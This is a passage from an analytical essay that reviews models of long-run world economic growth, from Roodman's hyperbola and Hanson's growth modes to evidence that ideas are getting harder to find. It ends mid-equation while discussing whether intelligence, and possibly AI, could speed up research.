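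His main series begins in 10,000 BC with 4 million people living on the equivalent of $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in all, and reaches $73.6 trillion in 2019. (Both figures are in 1990 dollars.) Leaving aside a small term for wear and tear, his model is:

**growth rate = s · y^B + random shocks**

Here y is gross world product and s only sets the scale. The exponent B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is 1, doubling the economy doubles its growth rate, just as doubling the population doubles its growth rate in Kremer's simple model. If B is above zero, output becomes infinite at a finite date unless bad luck prevents it.

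Roodman added the shocks because events can have lasting effects on growth, which a smooth curve with measurement errors would miss. A plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, since there are fewer people to invent things, and an early invention has effects that build up for centuries. In his model, each shock likewise changes the path from then on. He used mathematics that economists had developed to price stock options, which also depend on many small random changes.

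He estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Doubling the world economy therefore raises its growth rate by about 46%, and each doubling takes about two thirds as long as the last. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a less technical account, describes thousands of simulated histories that start from the world of 10,000 BC. Output explodes before 3000 BC in one of them and still hasn't exploded by AD 5000 in others. The historical series mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

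Starting the simulations from 2019 gives a median explosion year of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. In the fitted model, the probability that no explosion ever happens is about 1 in 10^69. Roodman had hoped that random shocks would make an explosion possible rather than inevitable, but they only affect its timing.

The year 2047 looks early even if one accepts the estimate of B. Without shocks, for output to explode in 2047, the economy would need to have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. But world output had taken 19 years to double, which is less than 4% a year. If each later doubling took two thirds as long as the one before, output would become infinite around 2060.

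### What the infinity means

Roodman takes the forecast of infinite output only as a sign of direction, because the laws of physics forbid infinite output. Output may still increase enormously, and he considers AI the most plausible cause. The economy could also collapse if growth destroys the natural resources it depends on or produces a technology that gets out of control. A system that grows faster as it gets larger is unstable, so he concludes that the world economy may be less stable than the past two centuries suggest.

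He also argues that economic theory explains acceleration more easily than constant growth, so acceleration shouldn't be seen as a strange departure from the norm. In a model where output pays for more people, equipment, education and research, and each of these raises output in turn, growth almost never settles at a constant positive rate. In Kremer's terms, a constant rate would require λ/(1−α) to equal β exactly, and there is no reason why it should. Standard textbook models produce steady growth only because economists assume that technology or population grows at a steady rate.

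Population growth is the usual candidate for that steady driver. Roodman replies that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in income per person stayed remarkably even.

This is a good argument against treating 2% growth as a law of nature. It is a weaker argument for expecting acceleration, because a theory without a natural steady state also allows growth to slow down, as Roodman acknowledges. His forecast also depends on a single variable, output. The fitted equation does not include whether a richer world has more children or more researchers, so a dollar of output has the same effect on growth in 1950 as in 500 BC. The Malthusian link between output and population has since broken, and whatever has replaced it could easily be weaker.

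Evidence on research in rich countries suggests that new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Roodman cites an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that β, which measures this effect, is about 3.1 in the modern United States. In Kremer's model, that is just high enough to stop acceleration if land's share is a third. If land's share is a tenth, acceleration would continue, but only if population still rose with technology.

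Roodman gives a formula that connects B to the difficulty of research, under simplifying assumptions. His historical estimate of 0.55 implies that discoveries make later ones slightly easier. American data for 1930 to 2015 strongly suggest that discoveries make later ones harder, and putting those data into the same formula gives a B of about 0.15. Growth would still accelerate, but a doubling of output would raise the growth rate by only 11%, and by the same rough arithmetic as before, output would become infinite around 2190 instead of 2060.

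Roodman found where his single curve fails by refitting the model to only the data before each date and checking how surprising the next figure was. World output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of what the earlier data implied, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. The four figures since 1990 were all unusually low. If the model were right, high and low results would be scattered at random. Three high results in a row suggest that the nineteenth century broke with the earlier pattern, and Roodman accepts that his model isn't flexible enough to produce an event as large and sudden as the industrial revolution.

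## Growth as a series of distinct modes

The nineteenth-century jump in growth, which Roodman's smooth curve can't easily explain, fits an older account. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) argued that the economy grew at a roughly constant rate for very long stretches, which he calls growth modes, and that a few transitions between them each made it grow more than a hundred times faster. On this view, steady growth today is no evidence against a future jump, because growth was also steady before the earlier jumps.

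Hanson revised the paper several times. The figures below come from the May 2000 web version, except where a later version or article gives a different figure.

### Fitting the modes

Hanson used 54 estimates of world product spanning two million years, measured by how many people it could support at subsistence level. Most came from the economic historian Brad DeLong, who estimated income per person in the distant past from how fast the population was growing. For the time before 10,000 BC, Hanson substituted two newer population estimates of about 10,000 people in 2 million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC.

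He first treated world product as the sum of several economies, each growing at its own constant rate. For example, a farming economy of 1,000 units might double every 900 years while a new economy of 1 unit doubles every 15 years. After 75 years the new economy has reached 32 units, about 3% of the total. After 150 years it has 1,024 units to farming's 1,122, and after 225 years it has 32,768 to farming's 1,189. Neither economy's growth rate changed, but the total went from doubling about every 900 years to doubling about every 15.

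The best fit of this kind has four terms, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. Its average error is 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity in 2004. Hanson matched three of the terms to hunting, farming and industry, but the 58-year term, which dominates from 1730 to 1903, doesn't correspond to any obvious kind of economy. He thought the fit needed this term only because a plain sum makes the change from farming to industry too abrupt.

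He therefore tried a more flexible way of combining an old economy x with a new economy y:

**output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)**

Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, formula. If a is 1, it is a simple sum. If a is well above 1, the old and new economies substitute for each other, so output follows whichever is larger and the switch is sharp. If a is below 1, each makes the other more productive and the change is gradual. With this formula, three modes are enough, and the average error falls slightly to 1.7%.

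| Mode | Doubling time | When it began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings under this mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain growth | 34 million years | 550 million BC | unknown | about 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 150-fold | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 250-fold | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 140-fold | more than 9.2 by 2000 |

The top row is for comparison only. It shows the growth of the largest animal brains in the fossil record, which Hanson regards as the relevant kind of growth before there were people.

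The estimate of a is 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. Both make sense to him because hunters and farmers competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry, and industry supplied farmers with better technology.

The much smaller error is somewhat weaker evidence against the hyperbola than it seems. Each of Hanson's fits has eight adjustable parameters, while a hyperbola has two or three, and he doesn't report a statistical test that allows for the difference. The errors also come in waves lasting 500 to 1,500 years, so the fits tend to miss neighbouring data points in the same direction, and the 54 points provide less evidence than 54 independent ones would. The comparison also assumes that the ancient figures are accurate enough to distinguish jumps from smooth acceleration.

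There is particularly little evidence for the hunting mode. Population doubled about every 220,000 years between the dates of the two earliest estimates, and about every 250,000 years from the second date until 10,000 BC, when there were some 4 million people. Those rates are close, but they cover only two intervals. The earliest estimate rests on genetic evidence, and the researchers who supplied it concluded only that they "cannot reject exponential growth". Roodman starts his own main series at 10,000 BC because he finds earlier figures especially conjectural.

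### Why a new mode might begin

If the economy could have grown faster, it is puzzling that it didn't do so earlier. Hanson's simplest answer is that a faster mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. In another version, people discover the new mode by chance, and people in a larger economy make more attempts. Either way, the transition comes when the economy reaches roughly the right size.

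A new mode should exist on a small scale well before it affects total growth. Farming populations grew for several thousand years before they dominated. For industry, Hanson looked for something already growing at the modern rate while the rest of the economy grew slowly, and found scientific journals. Their number has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product took around a century to double. So the industrial mode might be a new way of spreading knowledge, through networks of specialists who write for others in their subject. Under farming, knowledge spread mainly as seeds and tools passed from place to place among less specialised people.

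Hanson rightly calls this evidence weak. He also lists the number of "important" discoveries, which doubled every 20 years, and the number of American engineers, which doubled every 10. With several counts to choose from, it isn't surprising that one matches the 15-year doubling time.

It is also unclear why the growth rate should stay constant within a mode. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson describes two opposing forces: innovators use up the easy ideas, but a larger economy can explore more ideas at once. The growth rate stays constant only if these forces cancel almost exactly for thousands of years, the coincidence Roodman considers so unlikely. Hanson gives no reason to expect it. In the ideas equation, a transition would then be a sudden rise in δ, and the equation doesn't explain what could cause one.

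Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, explains rare transitions by luck and elapsed time instead of scale. He borrows the "hard steps" model, which the astrophysicist Brandon Carter devised to explain why intelligent life appeared so late in the Earth's habitable period. Suppose a transition requires k separate steps, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than the time available. Then:

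**chance that all k steps are complete by time t is proportional to t^k**

Naudé's six steps to the Industrial Revolution are a large population, skilled people, a shift to smaller families, suitable institutions, a culture that applied science to technology, and cheap energy. With six steps, doubling the available time multiplies the chance of completing all of them by 64, so if the transition happens at all, it probably happens late.

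Naudé dates the start of the Industrial Revolution to about 1700, using a statistical procedure that finds the level of world output above which the figures best follow a power law. The six steps play no part in the calculation. When he fits the steps model to output between AD 1 and 1700, he gets a k of 0.6 instead of 6. He then reconstructs the output figures so that they rise with the sixth power of time, which assumes what he needed to show. Carter's formula gives the probability of a transition, and there is no reason for output to follow the same curve. The list is a sensible account of why industrial revolutions are rare, though smaller families came well after 1700 in most places. It doesn't help predict another speed-up, and Naudé doesn't expect one to last, because he thinks physical limits will end economic growth in less than 400 years.

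### Forecasting the next mode

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumes that it will speed up growth by a factor similar to those of earlier modes. In the CES fit, the past speed-ups were about 150-fold, 250-fold and 140-fold. Dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years by each gives a next doubling time of 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. He calls this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

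The precision comes from the choice of formula. The four-term sum fits the same data almost as well, but its speed-ups range from about 4-fold to 270-fold. Dividing its 15-year industrial doubling time by these speed-ups gives a next doubling time of about three weeks to four years.

The timing depends on what else stays the same from one mode to the next. The table shows the dates from the CES fit under different assumptions.

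| What the industrial mode has in common with an earlier mode | Date of the next transition |
|---|---|
| World product doubles as many times as under farming | 1976 |
| World product doubles as many times as under hunting | 1996 |
| World product doubles as many times as brains did | 2072 |
| The industrial part alone doubles, while it dominates, as many times as the farming or hunting part did | 2067 or 2075 |
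| The industrial part alone doubles, while it dominates, as many times as brains did | 2120 |

The four-term sum gives the dates 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162. Hanson concludes that a transition is likely within a century, but two of the six dates from his preferred fit had already passed when he wrote.

Hanson's forecast changed as he revised the work. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), a short message announcing the idea in June 1998, he expected a new mode within 50 years or so, with a doubling time between one month and four years. By May 2000 he wrote that the economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within the next century, to a doubling time of perhaps two weeks. In the later version of the paper, "will likely" became "could", and the doubling time became two weeks or less. An abstract that seems to belong to this version describes his evidence as only "weakly" suggesting a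 mode that doubles in days.

The 2008 article's projected doubling time of a week to a month doesn't match its other figures. It says that the economy now doubles about every 15 years, and another speed-up of between 60-fold and 250-fold would shorten that to between three weeks and three months. Getting a range of roughly a week to a month requires starting from the 6.3-year doubling time, which the article doesn't mention.

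Hanson also asks what could cause such a jump. Because an improvement to one small part of the economy can't speed up the whole, he rules out advances such as nanotechnology, which would mainly cut the cost of capital in manufacturing, less than a tenth of the American economy. Labour is a much larger part, since about two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. Machines that could do most mental work would be quicker to produce than trained adults, and their cost would fall as computers got cheaper. Faster growth would in turn pay for more computer development. He expected these machines to be computer copies of human brains, but his argument applies to any machine that does most important mental tasks as well as people do. Unlike Good's argument, it doesn't require machines to become more and more intelligent.

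### Testing the model

Hanson tested the approach by refitting it to the data up to 1900 and forecasting the twentieth century, when world product grew 37-fold. The four-term sum predicted 35-fold growth. The CES fit, which he prefers, predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the transition to industry in 2060 instead of 2020. But its estimate of the industrial doubling time was 6.4 years, almost the same as the 6.3 years from the full data. He concluded that the model's estimates of growth rates are more reliable than its estimates of timing.

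That conclusion is generous, because the 1900 and 2000 fits give similar estimates of a future growth rate that nobody has ever observed. They project a world economy that doubles every 6.3 years, but world product took about 19 years to double after 2000, three times as long.

Comparing 19 years directly with 6.3 overstates the CES fit's error, though, because the fit has the economy only halfway through a gradual change to industry in 2020. Growth then should be midway between the farming and industrial rates, which means a doubling time of about 12.5 years. From 2000 to 2019, the CES fit implies that world product grew about 2.7-fold, and the four-term sum implies about 2.4-fold. In Roodman's figures, it doubled. Both fits overestimated growth, but they were much closer than the hyperbola Hanson compared them with, which had output becoming infinite in 2004.

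The CES fit also matches the late twentieth century poorly. It implies that growth rose from about 3.7% a year in 1950 to 5.1% in 2003. In his 2008 article, Hanson describes growth over those years as relatively steady and says that the data offer little support for a recent acceleration. Steady growth is more consistent with a mode that has a fixed doubling time than with the long, slow transition in his preferred fit, in which growth wouldn't reach 90% of the full industrial rate until the 2230s.

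Using actual recent growth changes the forecast less than one might expect. If the industrial doubling time is 19 years, growth became about 48 times faster in the shift from farming to industry. Another speed-up of that size, or of the 250-fold size seen in the shift from hunting to farming, would give a next doubling time of between one and five months. The later dates change more, with world product reaching 16 doublings, as many as brains did, around 2130 instead of 2072.

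A more serious weakness is that the model has only three speed-ups, and one of them compares growth in animal brain size with growth in the human population, which leaves only two that compare one economy with another. If growth were equally likely to speed up or slow down at each transition, three speed-ups in a row would happen by chance one time in eight. The size of the speed-ups is also sensitive to the oldest data. If the hunting population had grown from 10,000 to 4 million in 200,000 years instead of two million, it would have doubled about every 23,000 years, and farming would have been a 25-fold speed-up instead of a 250-fold one.

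*A note on historical economic growth*, a post on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, similarly argues that there is no strong reason for modes to arrive on a regular schedule or bring regular speed-ups, so Hanson's forecast is only a best guess about what happens if they do. The post still finds the guess reasonable. It argues that either modes or smooth acceleration would make explosive growth this century plausible, although the case would be a bit weaker with modes. This seems right. Two past jumps show that growth rates can change enormously, but they are too few to predict the size or timing of another.

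Hanson later checked his model against archaeological evidence in a blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*. The model treats the whole forager era as one mode. Many researchers believed that human behaviour had changed suddenly about 50,000 years ago, in a burst of art and invention, which would be a problem for the model. Hanson cites evidence that the burst never happened. The anthropologists Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks had argued that modern behaviour developed gradually in Africa over some 300,000 years. Newer work suggested that hunters were making stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than archaeologists had thought, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan contained objects typical of much later villages.

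These findings remove a possible counterexample to the modes view, but they don't favour modes over smooth acceleration, since a hyperbolic curve has no sudden burst 50,000 years ago either. According to the post, growth accelerated smoothly from around 100,000 years ago until farming was nearly at full speed about 5,000 years ago. That is hard to reconcile with the CES fit, in which farming abruptly replaced hunting around 5000 BC.

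### Where a series of modes would end

Roodman points out that if the series of modes in Hanson's model continues, output becomes infinite at a finite date, as it does in the hyperbola, even though exponential growth keeps output finite within each mode. Suppose each mode lasts for ten doublings and grows 150 times as fast as the one before. With a doubling time of 15 years, the present mode lasts 150 years, the next lasts a year, and the one after that lasts about two and a half days. Infinitely many such modes fit into about 151 years, so output becomes infinite by the end of that time.

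Hanson considers an infinite series of growth modes unreasonable, and he accepts that the economy may already be near a limit, in which case the next change would not be a speed-up. But he argues that after several past jumps, one more is worth taking seriously. He also expects that any very fast growth that followed would be brief. Even a fairly slow new mode, in which the economy doubled every two years, would make it a million times larger in forty years, and he finds it very likely that growth would reach fundamental physical limits within a few decades at most.

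If growth follows a hyperbola, its rate should be rising now, whereas if the economy is in the middle of a mode, the rate should stay about the same until a faster-growing part of the economy becomes large enough to noticeably raise the overall rate.

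## Why progress in modern economies has been steady or slowing

In the richest countries, the growth rate has hardly risen for two centuries. According to Roodman's figures, American income per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, making Americans about 29 times richer. If the growth rate had risen in proportion to income, as the population's growth rate rises with population in Kremer's simple model, American incomes would have become infinite around 1880.

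The United States has long been a frontier economy, one that already uses the best technology available. Poorer countries can grow faster for a while by copying that technology, as Japan did before it caught up and slowed down. Frontier economies have little left to copy, so their growth per person is a rough guide to how fast useful new ideas arrive. According to Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, frontier income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up and some recent signs of slowing. The same study argues that advanced AI could push world growth above 30% a year, so this evidence wasn't selected by a sceptic.

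World population growth fell from about 2% a year in the 1960s to about 1% by 2019. The growth rate of total output is roughly the sum of the growth rates of population and income per person, so fewer births slow world economic growth even if each person's income rises as fast as before. Roodman describes the conventional forecast that follows from these figures, in which world economic growth settles at 2.5% a year or less this century.

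### Inventions that can happen only once

The economist Robert Gordon thinks that even 2% was unusually good. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that the century after 1870 brought changes that could happen only once. American homes got electric light, sewers, and running water, which ended the need to carry water by hand. Travel sped up from the pace of a horse to that of a jet airliner by 1958, and airliners have flown no faster since, apart from Concorde and its Soviet rival.

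Gordon's main figures are for total factor productivity (TFP), which economists use as a rough measure of technology. They calculate its growth by subtracting the contributions of labour and capital from the growth of output. American TFP grew by 1.89% a year from 1920 to 1970 and by 0.57% from 1970 to 1994. Computers and the Internet raised its growth to 1.03% a year from 1994 to 2004, but it fell to 0.40% from 2004 to 2014. Gordon expected output per person to grow by only 0.8% a year from 2015 to 2040, partly because of ageing, debt and stalled progress in education, but it grew faster than that in the decade after he wrote.

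Gordon's list of great inventions has the same weakness as Kurzweil's milestones, since he chose it in hindsight. The productivity figures avoid that weakness, but they show only that growth slowed, not that the supply of great inventions ran out. The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2017) calls forecasts of stagnation "doomster prophecies", although he grants that near-stagnation describes about 97% of recorded history. He thinks the obstacles that held growth back before industrialization have largely gone, and he sees no technological reason for growth to stop.

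### Why knowing more need not speed progress

Charles Jones's semi-endogenous growth theory shows how knowledge can keep accumulating without making growth any faster. Research inside the economy produces growth, but population growth, which the theory takes as given, determines its long-run pace. Jones (2022) bases the theory on the ideas equation with β above zero in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*.

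Suppose λ is 1, β is 3, the number of researchers grows by 1% a year and technology grows by 2%. Each 1% improvement in technology makes the next one about 3% harder, so research becomes about 6% harder each year while the number of researchers grows by 1%. Technology's growth rate therefore shrinks by about 5% of its own value each year, from 2% to 1.9% after the first year. It stops shrinking when the number of researchers grows fast enough to offset the rising difficulty, which happens at the long-run rate given earlier, λ/β times the growth rate of the number of researchers, or a third of 1% a year here. If technology starts out growing more slowly than that, the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty, and technology's growth speeds up until it reaches the long-run rate.

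The level of technology, A, does not affect that long-run rate. A society with ten times as much knowledge ends up growing at the same rate as a less advanced one if its research workforce grows equally fast. Hiring more researchers doesn't permanently raise the growth rate either. If a country doubles the share of its people who do research, it gets a burst of progress and a permanently higher level of technology, but growth then falls back to its long-run rate. Using Jones's formula for how long such a burst lasts and the numbers above, growth would move halfway from 2% to its long-run rate in about 15 years.

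This makes two centuries of steady growth hard to explain. Jones attributes it in the United States to a series of one-off boosts. Population growth accounts for only about 20% of American growth since 1950. The rest came from longer schooling, a rising share of people in research around the world, and better use of talent, for example when employers stopped shutting women and Black Americans out of skilled jobs. None of these can continue forever, because there are limits to how long people can spend in school and what share of them can be researchers. Once these boosts end, growth would fall from 2% a year to about 0.4%, the fifth that comes from population growth, and lower still if the population shrinks. Jones also describes forces that could offset the slowdown, including research by the many talented people in China and India who never had the chance to do it, and research by AI.

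The theory also answers one of Roodman's objections, that American population growth fell fourfold while income growth stayed steady. Americans use ideas from everywhere, so the growth of their own population has little effect on their income growth. But Jones has to accept it as a coincidence that schooling, research spending and wider access to jobs, which had different causes, together kept growth near 2% for 150 years. His theory therefore explains the lack of acceleration better than it explains the steadiness.

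### Measuring how hard ideas are to find

Everything in Jones's theory depends on β being above zero. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested this by comparing progress with the effort that went into it:

**research productivity = growth rate of technology / effective number of researchers**

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" calculates the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers, so that a pay rise for the same scientists does not count as more research. If λ were 1 and β were 0, research productivity would stay constant, and 23 times as many researchers would produce 23 times the growth rate. American research effort rose about 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, but TFP growth fell to a little over half its earlier rate, so research productivity fell by a factor of about 41.

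Bloom and colleagues repeated the exercise for particular technologies. The table shows the values of β that Jones reports from this work, assuming λ is 1. The last column shows how many times more researchers it takes to get the same percentage improvement each time the technology doubles.

| Technology | Measure of progress | β | Effort needed after each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| American economy | TFP | about 3 | 8 times as much |
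| Computer chips | Transistors per chip | 0.2 | 1.15 times |
| Corn and soybeans | Yields | 6 to 7 | 64 to 128 times |

Chips have the lowest β even though their research productivity fell faster than that of the economy as a whole, by about 7% a year compared with 5%. This is because β measures how much harder research gets for a given amount of progress, and chips made enormous progress. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or some twenty times in four decades, while research effort rose 18-fold, so each doubling took only about 16% more researchers than the one before.

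In medicine, Bloom and colleagues compared falling death rates with the number of clinical trials. In 1985, each published cancer trial was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people, but by 2006 the figure was just over one year. The data can't show which trials saved lives or how much of the improvement came from people quitting smoking, so this evidence is weaker than that on chips and crops.

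Critics mostly accept that research productivity fell, but dispute the reason. Nintil, a blog on science and progress, points out that Intel's spending dominates the count of chip research, so Intel may have become less efficient while ideas stayed just as easy to find. Bad management could explain some of the decline at one firm, but it's a less likely explanation for the same pattern in farming, medicine and the whole economy, unless research everywhere became less efficient at once. That is possible, since rules, grant applications and administration have grown in many fields.

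### How close β is to the limit

Growth can accelerate in a farming society even when β is high. In Kremer's model, it does so as long as β is less than λ/(1−α). If land's share of output (1−α) is a third, the estimate of β for the American economy is almost exactly at that limit.

Kremer's estimate was far below it, with β at half of λ, because he used population growth of 1% a year as a stand-in for growth in research effort. American research effort grew 4% to 5% a year, which raises β to between two and three times λ. This sort of change is why Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, warns that with newer data for a key parameter, Kremer's model "may no longer predict hyperbolic growth".

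The difficulty of separating λ from β matters less here than in most uses of the equation. When growth is steady, the data reveal only the ratio of the two, and the condition needs nothing more. Dividing both sides by λ gives:

**1/(1−α) > β/λ**

So the result depends mainly on land's share, which nobody knows precisely for ancient farming. Near the boundary, even a tiny change in that share can change the result. If α is 0.68 instead of 0.667, the limit on β/λ is 3.125 instead of 3, and an economy with a ratio of 3.1 accelerates again. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* reports that the economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found the same cut-off of 0.68 for an economy in which AI does the work, though it disputes their conclusion.

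It is also doubtful that a β from twentieth-century laboratories applies to farmers choosing seeds in 3000 BC. Growth clearly sped up between 10,000 BC and the industrial era, but Kremer's model, with a ratio of 3.1 and land's share at a third, implies that it slowed slightly. Either land's share was smaller, or ideas were easier to find, or growth sped up for reasons other than the number of inventors. Garfinkel leans toward the last explanation. He thinks Kremer's model overstates how much innovation contributed to preindustrial growth, since farming economies also grew by clearing land and bringing in crops from elsewhere.

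### Percentages or fixed amounts

All these estimates count a new idea as a percentage improvement. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on an early version of the paper by Bloom and colleagues, questions that benchmark. Adding 1% to a very productive economy is a much larger absolute gain than adding 1% to a poor one, so perhaps it should take more people.

The objection holds for chips but not for the whole economy. The absolute improvement per researcher is proportional to A^(1−β). For chips, β is 0.2, so each researcher adds about 74% more transistors every time chip density doubles. By that measure, chip design became much easier. For the whole economy, β is 3, so the absolute improvement per researcher falls to a quarter with each doubling. As Jones notes, fixed-size improvements are getting harder as well.

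In *Additive Growth*, the economist Thomas Philippon (2022) goes further and argues that technology itself grows by fixed amounts. He finds that TFP rises in a straight line across countries and periods. If technology starts at 100 and gains 2 units a year, it grows by 2% at first, but it takes 50 years to double, then 100 years to double again, then 200. Under hyperbolic growth, each doubling would instead take less time than the last.

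In his main American test, described in the newspaper column *Here's the Secret Ingredient in Economic Growth*, Philippon fitted an exponential curve and a straight line to TFP from 1947 to 1983 and extended both to 2019. The straight line stayed close to the actual figures, while the exponential curve rose far above them. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Callum Jones (not Charles Jones), Lopez-Salido and Philippon have since strengthened the case for the additive model. They started by assuming it was unlikely, and the American data still favoured it. Professional forecasts and data from other countries also fit the additive model and not the exponential one.

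This is good evidence about recent decades, but linear growth is harder to tell from exponential growth than it sounds. If a straight line and an exponential curve start together and meet again after one doubling, they are only about 6% apart at the midpoint. American TFP growth also slowed sharply in the early 1970s. An exponential curve with a lower growth rate from then on would look much like a straight line too, although it requires a break that the additive model doesn't need. *Is growth linear, not exponential?*, from The Roots of Progress, also explains that economists don't measure TFP directly. It is whatever remains after they account for labour and capital, so any mistake about those ends up in TFP.

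Philippon's additive model also needs breaks to fit longer periods, because the amount technology gains each year rose in the late 1600s, in the early 1800s and around 1930. The long record looks like several straight lines, each steeper than the one before, much as Hanson's record looks like several exponential curves. Additive growth within a period explains why progress has slowed in percentage terms, but it gives no reason to think the line can't steepen again.

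### Whether papers and patents have become less disruptive

Researchers have also looked for a slowdown in the content of science, using citations. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk studied 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Their idea was that a breakthrough makes earlier work obsolete, so people who cite it stop citing what came before. They scored each paper over the five years after publication:

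**disruption = (later papers citing only it − later papers citing both it and its references) / (both of those groups + later papers citing only its references)**

If eight later papers cite only the paper, two cite both the paper and its references, and ten cite only the references, the paper's score is (8 − 2)/20, or 0.3. A paper that completely displaces earlier work scores 1, and one that only builds on it scores −1. Between 1945 and 2010 the average score for papers fell by more than 90% in every broad field, and the average for patents also fell steeply from 1980 to 2010. But the number of highly disruptive works stayed about the same while the total number of papers grew rapidly. A constant number of breakthroughs a year, from a growing number of scientists, would fit both Philippon's straight line and a high β.

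However, the score has a serious flaw. If the database lists no references for a paper, the paper scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because no later paper can be counted as citing its references too. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst et al., 2024) found many old papers like this, including some whose references the database had missed, and attributed most of the decline to these records becoming rarer. Longer reference lists cause a separate problem, because the more papers an article cites, the more likely a later author is to cite one of them too. Park and colleagues replied that a decline remains after they allow for papers without references. They may be right, but the original result depends so much on how databases record citations that the productivity figures are much better evidence of a slowdown.

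### The broken-link explanation

The writer Scott Alexander agrees that growth stopped accelerating, but he attributes this to birth rates. His Slate Star Codex essay *1960*, which credits most of its good ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, plots how long the world economy took to double at different dates. Until around 1960, the points lie close to a line that would reach zero in the early twenty-first century. After that, the doubling times stop shrinking.

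Alexander argues that growth sped up through the loop in Kremer's model until families in richer countries chose to have fewer children than they could afford. Additional wealth then went into machines instead of more people. In his words, "tractors can't invent things", so a larger economy no longer produced a correspondingly larger number of inventors.

Alexander also gives an unusual account of the Industrial Revolution, in which technology stayed on its earlier trend. As in Kremer's fuller model, incomes rose once technology improved faster than the population could grow. He finds that Britain fits a hyperbolic curve only between about 1650 and 1850. Before then, plague kept the population down, and afterwards families got smaller. He calls the essay "very speculative" and admits that this part depends on judging many heavily transformed graphs by eye.

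If progress stopped accelerating only because money no longer produces more researchers, acceleration could resume as soon as something restored that link, and Alexander suggests that AI might. Extra researchers would help much less if ideas are running out.

But the break in the link from wealth to children around 1960 can't be the whole explanation. World population more than tripled between 1800 and 1960, so with β at zero, technology should have been advancing more than three times as fast by the end. Yet American income per person grew at much the same rate throughout. Some of the early growth came from catching up with Britain, which could hide part of an acceleration, but probably not a threefold one. After birth rates fell, the number of researchers kept growing faster than the population, because a growing share of people went to university and into research. With β at zero, that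 would have made growth rise sharply.

Alexander mentions both the rising share of researchers and the loss of easy discoveries, and he expects the two to roughly cancel out on a graph that covers thousands of years. His explanation therefore already assumes that discoveries get harder, and the remaining dispute is about how much harder. If researchers multiplied in proportion to technology, growth would accelerate only if β/λ were below 1. The estimate for chips is well below 1, while the estimate for the American economy is about 3.

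In the discussion under Garfinkel's essay, Christiano says that each doubling of output has brought a significant chance of acceleration, and that decades of slow growth should make people take continued stagnation more seriously. His best single guess is still that growth will eventually speed up again.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Comparing countries by when their birth rates fell won't settle why progress has been steady or slowing, because ideas cross borders and there is effectively only one world population to observe.

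Individual fields are more useful for testing whether researchers are in short supply or ideas are getting harder to find, because the number of researchers in a field can change for reasons unrelated to birth rates. If researchers are in short supply, progress should slow only where research effort stops growing, whereas if ideas are getting harder to find, it should slow or hold steady even where effort multiplies. The case studies by Bloom and colleagues show progress slowing or holding steady despite growing effort, most strongly for crops.

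They can't show, though, whether ideas became harder to find or researchers duplicated each other's work. A better test would be a field where the number of researchers rose suddenly and later fell, for example because a government opened and then closed a large programme. If the number rose tenfold and λ were 0.5, progress per researcher would immediately drop to about a third of its earlier level because of duplicated work, and would recover when the extra researchers left. If the cause were instead a high β, progress per researcher would fall gradually as discoveries accumulated, and would stay low after they left.

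A third possible explanation is the changing mix of industries. The economic historian Anton Howes, commenting on Garfinkel's essay, points out that farming and manufacturing are still making large gains in productivity, but that both are now such small parts of rich economies that the gains barely affect the total. National growth could then slow even if ideas in those industries were as easy to find as ever. Economists can test this by measuring research productivity within each industry, as Bloom and colleagues did for crops and chips. Their results suggest that the changing mix is at most part of the answer, because research productivity fell steeply within farming.

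## What the forager comparison shows about intelligence and culture

The evidence on populations, economies and laboratories comes from people with much the same kind of brain. Foragers of 30,000 years ago belonged to our species, and a child from one of their camps would probably do fine in a modern school. These foragers therefore differed from modern engineers in knowledge, population and institutions, but had roughly the same inherited intelligence.

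This makes the comparison good evidence that knowledge, population size and institutions together matter enormously. But it can't directly show what greater intelligence would do, because no society in it had noticeably better brains than the others. Urban doesn't address this limitation when he applies a pattern based on knowledge to a machine that advances by becoming smarter.

The ideas equation has no separate term for intelligence. It is hidden in δ, along with everything else that affects how much each researcher achieves. Suppose that better technology could also produce better researchers, so that δ rose in proportion to A^γ (gamma). The equation would become:

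**growth rate of technology is proportional to L^λ · A^(γ−β)**

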